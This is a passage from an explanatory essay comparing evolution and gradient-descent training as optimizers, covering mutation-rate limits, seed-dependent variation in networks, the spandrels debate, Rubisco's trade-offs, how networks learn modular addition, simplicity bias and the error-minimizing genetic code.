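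Among vertebrates the evidence is much weaker. *Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates* (Bergeron, Besenbacher and colleagues, 2023) reports sequencing parents and offspring from 68 species and finding that mutation rates varied 40-fold. Effective population size explained about 8% of the variation, or 31% among mammals alone. Generation time explained 15%, and because species with long generations also tend to have small populations, it could account for the correlation between population size and mutation rate. According to Lafond and colleagues, a 2026 analysis by Weinstein and Roy tried to separate the two factors and found no independent effect of population size.

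The thesis *Population Genetics of Mutation Rate Evolution* suggests how generation time could produce the pattern. Among eight mammal species, the long-lived ones accumulated fewer mutations per year after puberty, which suggests better DNA repair. But their reproductive lives were so much longer that they still passed on more mutations per generation. The review *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* considers the drift barrier a good explanation for the contrast between single-celled organisms and vertebrates, but a less certain one for differences among vertebrates.

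Liu and Zhang (2021) raise a more direct objection in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*. They estimated where the barrier should be in nine species, and every species had a mutation rate much higher than the barrier. The table shows five of these species, with mutations counted per generation in the functional part of the genome.

| Species | Effective population size | Estimated barrier | Measured rate | Measured rate / barrier |
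|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 19 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.70 | 47 |
| Fruit fly | 1 million | 0.0015 | 0.19 | 130 |
| Baker's yeast | 10 million | 0.0000005 | 0.0017 | 3,400 |
| *E. coli* | 400 million | 0.0000004 | 0.00083 | 2,100 |

These barriers depend heavily on assumptions about how harmful mutations are and how large the available improvements are. The calculation above gave 0.025, one-sixth of the estimate in the table, for a population with the human effective size. But a sixfold error would not close the gap for yeast.

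Liu and Zhang also let lines of yeast accumulate random mutations with almost no selection. If yeast were at the barrier, nearly all changes to its mutation rate should have been increases, and large decreases should have been rare. In one standard test of 44 lines, 19 had a significantly higher rate than the original strain and 13 had a significantly lower one. In ten of those 13, the rate had fallen by at least half. They conclude that selection keeps the rate up, perhaps because accurate copying takes time and energy, or because mutations are occasionally helpful.

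Lenski's bacteria show that the second explanation can be right. According to Lafond and colleagues, three of the twelve populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher within 8,500 generations, and then adapted faster than populations that kept the original rate. Bacteria in that experiment do not recombine, so a gene variant that raises the mutation rate stays linked to any helpful mutations it causes. In most sexual species, recombination would soon separate them.

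*Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes laboratory populations that lacked one DNA repair system and quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means, so, like the yeast, they had room for improvement. The paper still defends the drift barrier, arguing that selection acts on the total error rate, so when one repair system works well, others can deteriorate. This explains why a single system might be easy to improve, but it less easily explains mutations that halve the total rate in otherwise normal yeast. The pattern across species is good evidence that population size affects how far selection refines a trait, but the stronger claim that mutation rates are as low as drift allows is doubtful.

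### Errors that keep coming back

Selection could not make every genome perfect even in an infinitely large population without drift, because copying errors never stop. Suppose an error arises at rate μ per gene copy and each faulty copy lowers fitness by s. Selection removes a fraction s of the faulty copies each generation, so their frequency q settles where removal equals supply:

q = μ/s.

If μ is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ and s is 2%, only one copy in 1.7 million is faulty. Biologists call this mutation-selection balance.

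The errors add up across the genome. Each position lowers the average fitness of a diploid population by 2sq, which equals 2μ. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1937 that s cancels out because milder errors become proportionately more common. With 100 million such positions, the reductions add up to 2.4, and if the effects multiply, average fitness is e^(−2.4), or 9% of an error-free individual's fitness. No such individual exists, and real ones compete against others who also carry errors. Whether the population counts as near-optimal therefore depends on whether the feasible set includes the error-free genome.

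### How much information selection can store

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) examines how much of a genome selection can determine. It compares the genomes that evolve under selection with those that would evolve without it, and measures the difference in bits. A position counts as 2 bits if selection determines which of the four DNA letters occupies it, and as a fraction of a bit if selection only makes one letter somewhat more likely.

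Selection needs differences in fitness to do this. For one generation, they measure these differences by

C = Σ x w log₂ w,

where x is a genotype's share of the population and w its relative fitness. If half the population leaves twice the average number of offspring and the other half leaves none, C is 1. Kimura and later theorists had concluded that selection adds at most about C bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues prove a much higher limit of NC, or 2NC if selection acts on both parents.

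With Nₑ = 10,000 and C = 0.03, the new limit allows 600 bits per generation, or 600 million in a million generations, which is a tenth of what the human genome could hold. The older limit would allow only about 30,000 bits in the same time. The older results came from models without chance, in which selection has to spread a mutation through the whole population. In a finite population, drift will fix one version or another anyway, so weak selection only has to shift the odds, and it can do this at many positions at once. Hledík and colleagues doubt that human evolution came near the new limit, because some selection was probably strong and some of its effects were later reversed.

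A similar dispute concerns how much information selection can maintain against mutation. Reasoning by Haldane, and later by the chemist Manfred Eigen, suggested a limit of about 1/μ functional positions, or 83 million at the human mutation rate. For weak selection with free recombination, Hledík and colleagues derive a limit of roughly N/μ bits per unit of C, which is far more than the human genome can hold. Without recombination, the limit is around ln(N)/μ bits no matter how strong selection is.

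A genome can contain a large amount of information and still be far from optimal. In one simulation, each of 40 individuals had a genome with 1,000 positions, and the better version of each position raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits of information, with very little variation in fitness. But at 0.088 bits per position, the better version was present only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% without selection. A genome with all 1,000 better versions would have had roughly 25 times the fitness of a typical genome in the simulation.

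### Noise in gradient descent

The nearest thing to drift in SGD is the difference between the slope of the loss on a random batch and its slope on all the data. Take a single parameter at distance θ from its best value, with a loss of ½aθ². If the batch has B examples, the noise in the slope has a variance of σ²/B, where σ² is the variance for one example. The slope pulls the parameter back towards its best value and the noise pushes it away, until on average the loss is above its minimum by about

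ησ²/(4B).

The curvature a cancels out, as s did for copying errors, because a parameter with a weaker pull wanders further. A species has no control over its drift, but engineers can reduce this noise by using larger batches or by averaging the parameters over many steps so that random pushes in different directions cancel. They usually also lower the step size η towards the end of training. The training recipe in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), for instance, reduces it to a tenth of its peak. By the formula, this removes nine tenths of the excess loss, provided the parameter has time to settle.

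SGD also has no population in which a variant can die out. In a population of 1,000, an advantage of 0.0001 needs around 10,000 generations to have much effect, and drift usually eliminates or fixes the mutation well before then. If the mutation is lost, the population has to wait for it to arise again. A network parameter can always move back, so the effect of a weak slope can accumulate. With learning rate η, batch size B and per-example gradient noise σ, a constant slope g moves the parameter by ηgT in T steps, while noise typically moves it by ησ√(T/B). The slope's effect becomes larger than the noise's after about σ²/(Bg²) steps. If the slope is a thousandth as large as the noise in each step's gradient, that takes a feasible million steps.

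Gradients also carry more information than survival does. Each SGD step computes a separate slope for every parameter, while an animal's death depends on its whole genome and on luck. Longer training therefore counters noise better than longer evolution counters drift.

### Directions that the loss barely constrains

A closer counterpart to a neutral mutation is a change to a network's parameters that hardly affects the loss. Suppose a network predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. Only the sum w₁ + w₂ then affects the loss. The loss has the same slope with respect to both parameters at every step, so training never changes the difference between them. If the best sum is 1 and w₁ started 0.4 above w₂, training ends at 0.7 and 0.3. If w₂ had started 0.4 above w₁, it would have ended at 0.3 and 0.7 with exactly the same loss. The two networks give different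 answers when x₁ and x₂ differ, as when the coin in CoinRun is no longer at the right-hand end of the level.

Training corrects errors slowly in directions where the loss is almost flat. With a step size of 0.001 and a curvature of 0.0001, a parameter keeps 90% of its initial error after a million steps and 37% after ten million. Such an error adds very little to the loss, so we can infer little about the parameter from a near-optimal loss. This may also apply to behaviour that rarely matters in training, such as inconsistent choices between unusual options.

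In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called the problem underspecification. They trained networks that differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and often the order of the data. The networks scored about equally on ordinary test data but differed on harder tests. For example, networks that detect eye disease in photographs differed more when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

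Recent speech models show the same problem. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech recognizer with six random seeds. On clear recordings of the kind used in training, the error rates were all within 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. A larger model trained with three seeds had spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points. Common Voice is harder, which accounts for some of the wider spread, but the paper attributes most of it to the change in the type of recording. An engineer choosing among the six by their scores on the familiar recordings could not have known which would do well on Common Voice.

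Sometimes the seed affects even how well a model does on its training objective. *Through the Looking Glass* trained eight small language models for the same amount of time, varying only initialization and data order. Five reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) between 19.0 and 19.7, but the other three did worse, ending at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Such failures were rarer in the fifty runs of *PolyPythias* (2025), where accuracy was generally consistent between seeds. The only two outliers were also the only runs whose loss had suddenly spiked.

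Networks agree more closely when the data constrain them more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models trained from different seeds at several stages of training. The models first became more alike and then diverged, and only the larger ones slowly converged again. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, as we would expect if rare words provide too little evidence to settle the prediction. The large-scale internal organization of networks can be more consistent. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four small models with different seeds.

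Training can also make one trait consistent while leaving another to chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used three different seeds to train a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, but their accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change of data or method the researchers tried. They estimated that confirming a 6.3-percentage-point improvement would take about 11 runs of each version being compared, and a 3.2-point improvement about 40. An engineer who compares single runs may therefore keep a change that only seemed to help because of a lucky seed.

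## Constraints, trade-offs and solutions shaped by history

Even without noise, and with unlimited time, a selection process can only find the best of the designs open to it. The problem it faces is to

maximize f(x) over all x in C,

where C is the feasible set. If C grows, the best score can rise or stay the same but never fall. In the smallest possible set, which contains only the design itself, everything is optimal. Anyone who calls a design near-optimal therefore needs a good reason for choosing one C over another.

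### Where the limits come from

Physics sets the widest limit. An eye with a 3 mm pupil cannot separate two points of green light less than about 0.013 degrees apart, because light spreads when it passes through a small opening. Trade-offs between functions add further limits. A retina that pools signals from many receptors works in dimmer light but blurs fine detail, so no eye of a given size can be the best at both.

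Inherited structure is another kind of limit. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres of the retina lie in front of the receptors and leave the eye through a hole, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has its fibres behind the receptors and no blind spot, so physics allows the better layout. But the rest of the vertebrate eye develops around the existing layout, and a mutation that reversed the retina without changing anything else would probably ruin the animal's sight.

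Some designs never arise, so selection cannot act on them. Breeders selected roses for centuries without getting a blue one, because roses lack an enzyme needed to make the blue pigment delphinidin. In 2004 a Japanese company announced a bluish rose that carried a pansy gene for the enzyme.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box, shows how these limits can combine. On the left side it runs from the brain down into the chest, loops under the aorta and climbs back up to the throat. In a giraffe it is several metres long. The corresponding nerve in fish takes a short path behind one of the gill arteries. As necks grew longer and the heart moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve along, and at each step a slightly longer nerve was enough to keep the connection. A direct path is possible, but it comes with a misplaced artery. In up to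 1% of people the right nerve goes straight to the voice box because a nearby artery has developed in the wrong place, where it sometimes presses on the gullet.

### The Spandrels critique

The domes of St Mark's Basilica in Venice stand on round arches. Any dome supported this way leaves a tapering triangular space between each pair of neighbouring arches. Mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them, even though the spaces follow from putting domes on arches.

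Gould and Lewontin used this example in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979) because they thought biologists often made the visitor's mistake. They attacked a research programme based, in their words, on "faith in the power of natural selection as an optimizing agent". Its followers divided an organism into traits and made up an adaptive story for each. The only limit they recognized was competition between demands, so they counted even a poor trait as an adaptation, because it could be the best compromise. If one story failed, they replaced it with another. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to take seriously other explanations, such as drift, side effects of growth, and body plans inherited from distant ancestors.

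The charge is that if biologists can choose C after seeing the result, no observation can count against optimality. Suppose a model predicts that an animal should carry 10 seeds at a time, but it carries 8. A biologist can add a constraint that rules out loads above 8, and the load of 8 then counts as optimal.

Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that optimality models assume animals are optimal and are not meant to show it. The assumption lets a biologist work out what a proposed set of constraints and payoffs would lead to. If the prediction fails, something in the proposal was wrong.

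Parker's own research on dung flies is a good example. A male that mates for longer fertilizes more of the female's eggs, but with diminishing returns, and it has to wait longer before looking for another female. The best mating time t maximizes

g(t) / (T + t),

where g(t) is the share of eggs fertilized and T is the time spent searching for a female and guarding her afterwards. Parker estimated T at 156 minutes from field observations. To find g, he mated females with a normal male and one sterilized by radiation, and counted how many eggs hatched. The model predicted a mating time of 41 minutes, and the flies took about 36.

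Stopping 12% early can reduce success by much less than 12%. If g has the form 1 − e^(−ct), with c chosen to put the optimum at 41 minutes, males that stop at 36 minutes fertilize eggs at a rate only 0.5% below the maximum. The rate changes little near the optimum, so selection has little effect on the last few minutes.

The close match is evidence for the model because Parker did not choose T or g to produce it. If biologists explain the missing five minutes by saying that males get tired, and those five minutes are the only evidence of tiredness, they have added one adjustable number to fit one observation, so the model cannot fail. The explanation becomes testable if they can measure tiredness separately, or if it predicts something new, such as that well-fed males mate for longer. Parker and Maynard Smith's reply therefore works when independent evidence fixes C, but not when biologists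 adjust C until the model fits.

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, note that optimality models assume selection will overcome any genetic or developmental constraint on an important trait. A biologist who makes this assumption can learn about foraging or mating from a model that fits, but the assumption itself remains open to question. Orzack and Sober propose to test it by building models in which selection is the only important force and counting how often, across many traits, the models predict accurately.

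### Rubisco

Plants, algae and photosynthetic bacteria use an enzyme called Rubisco to take about 100 billion tonnes of carbon from their surroundings each year. It attaches carbon dioxide to a five-carbon sugar, and the result splits into two three-carbon molecules that the cell can build on. Rubisco is slow, even though it is about 3.5 billion years old and a plant's growth often depends on it. *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* (de Pins, Malbranke and colleagues, 2025) gives its median speed as 7 reactions per second, compared with about 79 for enzymes in the cell's central energy metabolism. Rubisco also sometimes attaches oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. The cell then has to spend energy recycling the product, and it loses one molecule of carbon dioxide for every two such mistakes.

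Whether a Rubisco is good depends on its surroundings. If C and O are now the concentrations of carbon dioxide and oxygen, each molecule of the enzyme fixes carbon dioxide at the rate

v = kC / (C + K(1 + O/K_O))

and makes vO/(SC) mistakes per second. Here k is the top speed, K is the carbon dioxide concentration that gives half the top speed when there is no oxygen, K_O describes how strongly oxygen interferes, and S is the specificity, the enzyme's preference for carbon dioxide. A low K means a high affinity for carbon dioxide. Wilson, Alonso and Whitney (2016), in *Evolving Methanococcoides burtonii archaeal Rubisco for improved photosynthesis and plant growth*, list these constants for tobacco and for the bacterium *Rhodospirillum rubrum*. The last two rows of the table follow from the formulas, with 250 micromoles of oxygen per litre in both cases.

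| | Tobacco | *R. rubrum* |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed k (per second) | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| K (micromoles per litre) | 11 | 149 |
| Specificity S | 81 | 12 |
| Net CO₂ fixed per second at 8 micromoles of CO₂ per litre, roughly as in a leaf | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Net CO₂ fixed per second at 1,200 micromoles of CO₂ per litre | 3.3 | 6.8 |

The bacterial enzyme is more than twice as fast as the tobacco enzyme and easily outperforms it when carbon dioxide is plentiful. In a leaf, however, the bacterial enzyme would lose carbon.

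In 2006 Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews argued that this trade-off is built into the chemistry. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are small molecules with few features an enzyme could use to tell them apart. Rubisco can discriminate better by binding tightly to the structure that forms as carbon dioxide joins the sugar, but this slows the next steps. Tcherkez and colleagues concluded that all Rubiscos may be nearly perfect for their surroundings. Savir, Noor and colleagues supported this in *Cross-species analysis traces adaptation of Rubisco toward optimality in a low-dimensional landscape* (2010). Rubisco's constants in different species lay close to a single curve, and each species seemed to be near the best point for its conditions.

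The chemical argument is an independent reason to believe in the trade-off, but the curve comes from the same enzymes whose optimality is in question. If a better combination of speed and specificity is possible but has never evolved, it is missing from the data and so from C.

The curve also rested on only about 20 species. *Revisiting tradeoffs between rubisco kinetic parameters* (Flamholz, 2019) used data on about 300 and found much weaker correlations, particularly between speed and specificity. Flamholz still considers Rubisco tightly constrained. The paper reports that speed varies less than twofold and specificity by about 30%, whereas the speeds of most enzymes vary five- to tenfold. But species may resemble each other simply because they are related, so this narrow variation is weaker evidence of constraint than it looks.

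Shared ancestry can also create false correlations. Suppose two ancestral plants differ by chance, one with a fast and unspecific Rubisco and the other with a slow and specific one, and each has ten descendant species that hardly change. A graph of all twenty species would seem to show a convincing trade-off, though it contains only two independent cases. Bouvier, Emms and colleagues allowed for this in *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* (2021) and found weaker trade-offs. They concluded that ancestry had limited the enzyme's adaptation more than all the trade-offs together. Tcherkez and Farquhar disagreed, attributing the differences between species mainly to the conditions in which each one photosynthesizes.

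### Is a better Rubisco possible?

One way to find out is to look for better enzymes in nature. Biologists knew of about 68,000 Rubisco sequences but had measured the speed of fewer than 200. De Pins and colleagues chose about 500 more to cover the unexplored groups and made the enzymes in *E. coli*. No natural Rubisco ran faster than about 30 reactions per second at 30 °C. The fast ones came mostly from microbes that live with little oxygen or that concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme, as expected from the trade-off. A reconstructed ancestor of one fast group reached 33 reactions per second.

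The ceiling is less certain because the researchers multiplied their measurements by 2.1 to match older methods. The plausible range for this factor is 1.7 to 2.8, which would put the ceiling between 24 and 40. De Pins and colleagues think Rubisco has probably reached the Pareto front, but they measured only speed, and an enzyme's position relative to the front also depends on its affinity and specificity.

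Another approach is to change the enzyme. Prywes, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape*, engineered *E. coli* so that its growth depended on Rubisco, and tested 8,760 single-amino-acid variants of the *R. rubrum* enzyme, over 99% of those possible. About 72% were worse than the original, and fewer than 0.14%, or about a dozen, seemed slightly better. The researchers purified 11 variants from bacteria that had grown better, but none had a higher top speed than the original, so the bacteria had probably just made more of the enzyme.

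This test used 1,200 micromoles of carbon dioxide per litre. At that concentration the original enzyme runs at 89% of its top speed, so a higher affinity could hardly help. Prywes and colleagues therefore repeated the test at lower concentrations and found a few mutations that improved affinity, some of them about threefold. The two they confirmed on purified enzyme reduced the top speed roughly in proportion to the gain in affinity and left specificity unchanged. Such a mutant does about as well as the original when carbon dioxide is scarce, because the rate is then proportional to k/K, but it does worse when carbon dioxide is plentiful.

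These results are good evidence that no single change makes this enzyme much faster. They are weaker evidence about combinations of changes, and plant and bacterial Rubiscos typically differ at more than 200 positions. The experiment also did not measure how oxygen affected each mutant.

*Directed Evolution of an Improved Rubisco* (Zhou and Whitney, 2019) describes a mutant Rubisco from the bacterium *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* with four amino acid changes. Its top speed is 27% higher and its catalytic efficiency (k/K) is 17% higher, with unchanged specificity, so each molecule fixes more carbon dioxide at any concentration. But cells assembled 40% less of the working enzyme. If nothing else changed, a cell with plentiful carbon dioxide would have 1.27 × 0.6, or 76%, of its original capacity to fix it.

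Wilson and colleagues doubled the top speed of an archaeal Rubisco, from 0.6 to 1.2 reactions per second, with one mutation. The enzyme's affinity for carbon dioxide fell, but its catalytic efficiency (k/K) still rose by about 45%. The archaeon probably uses Rubisco to break down the building blocks of RNA rather than to grow on carbon dioxide, so selection may never have favoured speed.

Evidence from plants counts more strongly against the idea that Rubisco is nearly perfect. Bouvier, Emms and Kelly (2024) reconstructed the enzyme's history in flowering plants. It changed very slowly, by about one amino acid every 7.2 million years, but speed, specificity and k/K all tended to improve. If they improved together, the earlier enzymes were not on the Pareto front, and today's may not be either. Cummins, Kannappan and Gready (2018) also argued, in *Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic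 Carbon Fixation*, that the enzyme may be less constrained than most biologists supposed.

The trade-off between speed and affinity is probably real, and it explains why plants do not have the fast bacterial enzyme. The stronger claim that Rubisco is as good as the trade-off allows remains unproven. Both claims depend on the assumption that C contains only Rubiscos. In 2016 Tobias Erb's group assembled 17 enzymes into a working cycle that fixes carbon dioxide, using a different carboxylase that does not react with oxygen in place of carbon dioxide. Plants are unlikely to evolve such a cycle, because it would be useless until most of its enzymes were in place, but an engineer could include it in the comparison.

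### Pareto fronts in animal traits

For most traits, biologists have no formula like the one for Rubisco. In 2012 Oren Shoval, Uri Alon and colleagues proposed a way to detect trade-offs from the shapes of animals alone. Suppose an animal has several tasks, and for each task i there is an ideal set of trait values aᵢ, called an archetype. Performance falls with the squared distance from the archetype. If task i has weight wᵢ in a species' way of life, and the weights add up to 1, the best design maximizes

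−Σ wᵢ|x − aᵢ|², which gives x = Σ wᵢaᵢ.

The best design is a weighted average of the archetypes. With two tasks, species with different ways of life should lie on a line between two archetypes, and with three they should fill a triangle. Shoval and colleagues reported such triangles in bat wings and the beaks of Darwin's finches, among other examples. They then inferred the tasks from the species near each corner. For the finches, the tasks seemed to be probing for food, crushing small seeds and crushing hard ones.

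Almost any cloud of points fits into some triangle, so Shoval and colleagues tested whether their data fit unusually well by comparing them with versions in which they had shuffled each trait among the species. Pim Edelaar objected in 2013 that this treats related species as independent. If all the species in a group descend from three ancestors and have changed little since, they form three clusters, which make a good triangle without any trade-off. Shuffling breaks up the clusters, so the comparison overstates how unusual the real triangle is.

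Mengyi Sun and Jianzhi Zhang tested a popular program for this analysis in 2021 and found that it often detected Pareto fronts in data that no optimization had shaped, partly because of shared ancestry and partly because users can prepare the data in many ways. Alon's group rejected the criticism in 2022 and said its published results held up under a new control for ancestry. Direct measurements of performance would be more convincing than either side's statistics. For example, biologists have found that finches with deeper beaks bite harder, which supports the claim that one corner of the triangle represents beaks specialized for crushing seeds. Even a genuine triangle covers only the designs that evolution has produced, so a better beak could still exist outside it.

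### How networks learn to add

A neural network's architecture limits which functions it can compute, and the training method makes some of those functions more likely than others. Researchers can study both effects in modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more.

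In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, does it. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It turns each number a into a position on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the positions of a and b with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

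together with the matching one for the sine. Finally it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With only one value of k, the best wrong answer scores 0.9985 and the correct one scores 1, so a small error could put the wrong answer ahead. The network therefore uses about five values of k and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that scores well for one value usually scores poorly for another, so the typical margin becomes hundreds of times larger.

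At first the network memorized its training examples and failed on most other pairs. It switched to the trigonometric method only after thousands more steps. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Both solutions fit the training examples, but the trigonometric one can do so with smaller parameters, so weight decay favours it.

Later work showed how much the architecture matters. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some networks add the positions of a and b instead of multiplying them, using

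cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2)cos(w(a + b)/2).

Adding is simpler than multiplying, but the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is almost zero for some pairs, so the network needs several values of k to cover them all. Transformers with ordinary attention, which sets how strongly each input affects the others, tended to learn the multiplying method. Networks with constant attention learned the adding method. Between these two cases, small changes in width or attention strength could switch which method a network learned.

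Depen Morwani and colleagues explained in 2023 why circles appear. For a simple type of network, they proved that, among parameters of a given total size, the solution with the largest margin between right and wrong answers consists of waves of this kind. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the multiplying and adding methods are versions of one more general algorithm, in which the number of values of k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. If so, networks learn the same general method, and their architecture and random seed determine the details.

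The programmer's method is just as accurate and shorter to write down. The networks learned a different one because it suits their components and how we train them. An engineer can therefore conclude from a network's perfect score that its method works, but not that it is the best or simplest among a wider set of methods.

### Simplicity bias

Training tends to produce functions that are simple in a certain sense, a tendency called simplicity bias. One source of this bias is gradient descent. In the earlier example, a network's two parameters only had to add up to 1. If both start at zero, they end at 0.5 each, which is the perfect solution with the smallest sum of squares. The starting point and the direction of the steps lead to this solution, since all perfect solutions have the same loss.

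A second source is that simple functions correspond to more parameter settings. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied small networks with seven on-off inputs and one on-off output in 2018. Such a network could in principle compute 2¹²⁸ different functions. If random parameters produced them all equally often, nobody would ever see the same one twice. In fact some simple functions came up again and again. The researchers explain this by an upper limit on the probability of a function f,

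P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of its shortest description and a and b are constants. If a is 1, the limit for a function with a description 20 bits shorter is about a million times higher. In 2021 Chris Mingard and colleagues found that SGD reaches particular functions about as often as one would by drawing random parameters and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. A solution may therefore turn up because it is common, even if rarer ones would work better on new data.

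Evolution has a similar bias. Iain Johnston and colleagues reported in 2022 that random genetic changes produce simple, symmetrical RNA shapes and protein complexes far more often than complicated ones. Biologists who find many symmetrical protein complexes in nature therefore cannot assume that selection favoured symmetry.

Simple solutions often help a network with new examples, but not always. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pairs of pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. In training, the digit always matched the vehicle, so either was enough to give the right answer. The networks relied on the digit, which is easier to recognize. When the researchers chose the digits at random, accuracy fell to about chance, even though the vehicle still determined the right answer. More training on the original pictures would hardly have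 helped, because using the digit alone had already brought the loss close to zero, which left almost no gradient for learning about vehicles.

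## Tests against a known optimum

Biologists still disagree about Rubisco because nobody knows the best enzyme that chemistry allows. Researchers have measured how far some other products of selection are from the best design, without assuming that selection works well.

### Ways to measure the gap

Suppose an existing design x scores f(x), and we want to know how much better the best feasible design would score. Physics sometimes sets a limit U that no design can exceed. A researcher may also search for a better design and find one, y. The gap must then satisfy

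f(y) − f(x) ≤ gap ≤ U − f(x).

If the feasible set is small, a computer can score every design in it and find the gap exactly. For large sets, researchers often draw designs at random and count how many beat x.

| Method | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | The gap is no larger than the distance to the limit | Perhaps no real design can reach the limit |
| Direct search | The gap is at least as large as the improvement found | The search may get stuck before it reaches the best design |
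| Complete enumeration | The exact gap | Better designs outside the set |
| Random alternatives | How rare such a good design is | How much better the best designs are |

A solution can be better than almost all others and still be far from the optimum. A golfer who can beat all but one in a million adults is about the six-thousandth best in the world, and would lose to the champion by several strokes a round.

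All four methods also require a score that measures what selection acted on. If selection acted on how few resources a cell needs to make an enzyme, a precise measurement of the enzyme's speed is little evidence of how well selection worked.

### The genetic code

Cells build proteins from 20 amino acids. Genes specify each one by a codon, a group of three DNA letters. There are 64 codons, so most amino acids have several, and three codons mean "stop". Cells sometimes misread a codon, which does little harm if the wrong codon stands for the same amino acid or a similar one. Biologists therefore score a code by

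cost = Σ P(c′|c) (h(c) − h(c′))²,

where P(c′|c) is the relative probability of misreading codon c as c′, and h is the polar requirement of the amino acid, roughly how strongly it attracts water.

*The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* (Freeland and Hurst, 1998) compared the natural code with random ones, taking into account that some misreadings are more common than others. Only one random code in a million did better. *On the efficiency of the genetic code after frameshift mutations* (2018) repeated the comparison with ten million codes and found that 2.8 in a million did better.

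The random codes in such comparisons usually keep the natural blocks of codons and shuffle the amino acids among them. This gives 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible codes, of which roughly seven trillion are better than the natural one. In *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code*, Omachi, Saito and Furusawa (2023) let almost any codon stand for any amino acid. They found no better code in ten billion ordinary random samples, so they used a method that steers towards rare, better codes, and estimated that one code in 10²⁰ beats the natural one. But this larger set contains about 10⁷⁹ codes, so about 10⁵⁹ of them are better. The natural code looks far more exceptional in the larger set only because that set contains so many bad codes.

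The natural genetic code beats nearly a million random alternatives, but a short search can find better codes. Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin (2007), in *Evolution of the genetic code*, calculated a cost of 2.65 for the natural code and an average of 6.87 for random ones. Their program then repeatedly exchanged the amino acids of two blocks, always choosing the exchange that reduced the cost most. Starting from the natural code, it reached a local optimum after nine exchanges. The natural code had already achieved 91% of the reduction from the random average to this optimum, whose cost must therefore be about 2.23. The program also started from 300 random codes. It improved 81% of them past the natural code and half of them to a cost below 2.23.

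David Ardell, who reviewed the paper, objected that evolution could hardly have made such exchanges because each one alters nearly every protein in the organism at once. Novozhilov and colleagues agreed that their model was unrealistic. The exchanges still show that better codes exist, and Ardell's objection helps explain why evolution did not reach them. Francis Crick suggested in 1968 that the code froze once organisms depended on too many proteins to survive a change.

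Smaller changes are a fairer test of whether the code is a local optimum. Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, checked all 1,159 codes that differ from the natural one in a single codon. When the harm from a wrong amino acid is proportional to the difference in polar requirement, none of these codes improves on the natural one if the most common misreading of the third letter is at least 4.2 times as likely as each of the other two. They estimate this ratio at 4.9 to 8.1. If the harm grows with the square of the difference, as in the usual formula, the ratio would have to be at least 214. Seo and colleagues treat this as a reason to prefer the first measure, but that reasoning is circular if we want to know whether the code is optimal.

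The study also added a second objective, which is to give more codons to the amino acids that proteins use most. The natural code does this, and it lies near the bend of the Pareto front between this objective and resistance to errors. Some of its shortfall in the older tests may therefore reflect a trade-off with something else that cells need.

An earlier version of the code may have come closer to the optimum. *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes* (2009) examined a possible ancestor with about ten amino acids, the exact number depending on how the uncertain codons are filled in. In two of four versions, no rearrangement scored better. The other two achieved over 98% of the possible improvement. There are at most 40 million arrangements, so a good one is much easier to find. The ancestor itself, however, is a reconstruction.

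### How fast enzymes are

An enzyme cannot act on a molecule before the two meet. Molecules with diffusion coefficient D reach a target of radius R at a rate of 4πDR per unit of concentration. For a radius of 1 nanometre and a typical small molecule, this is about 4 × 10⁹ meetings per second at one mole per litre, but only some of them happen at the enzyme's active site. *Enzymes for Which kcat/Km Is Close to the Diffusion-Controlled Limit*, an entry in the BioNumbers database, gives the resulting limit on catalytic efficiency (kcat/Km) as 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the same units.

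The average enzyme is 1,000 to 10,000 times below this limit, although textbooks often present enzymes that come close to it. *The moderately efficient enzyme* (Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues, 2011) collected measurements for several thousand enzymes and found that the average one performs about 10 reactions per second, with an efficiency of about 10⁵. Rubisco is known for being slow, but in tobacco it is slightly more efficient than the average enzyme.

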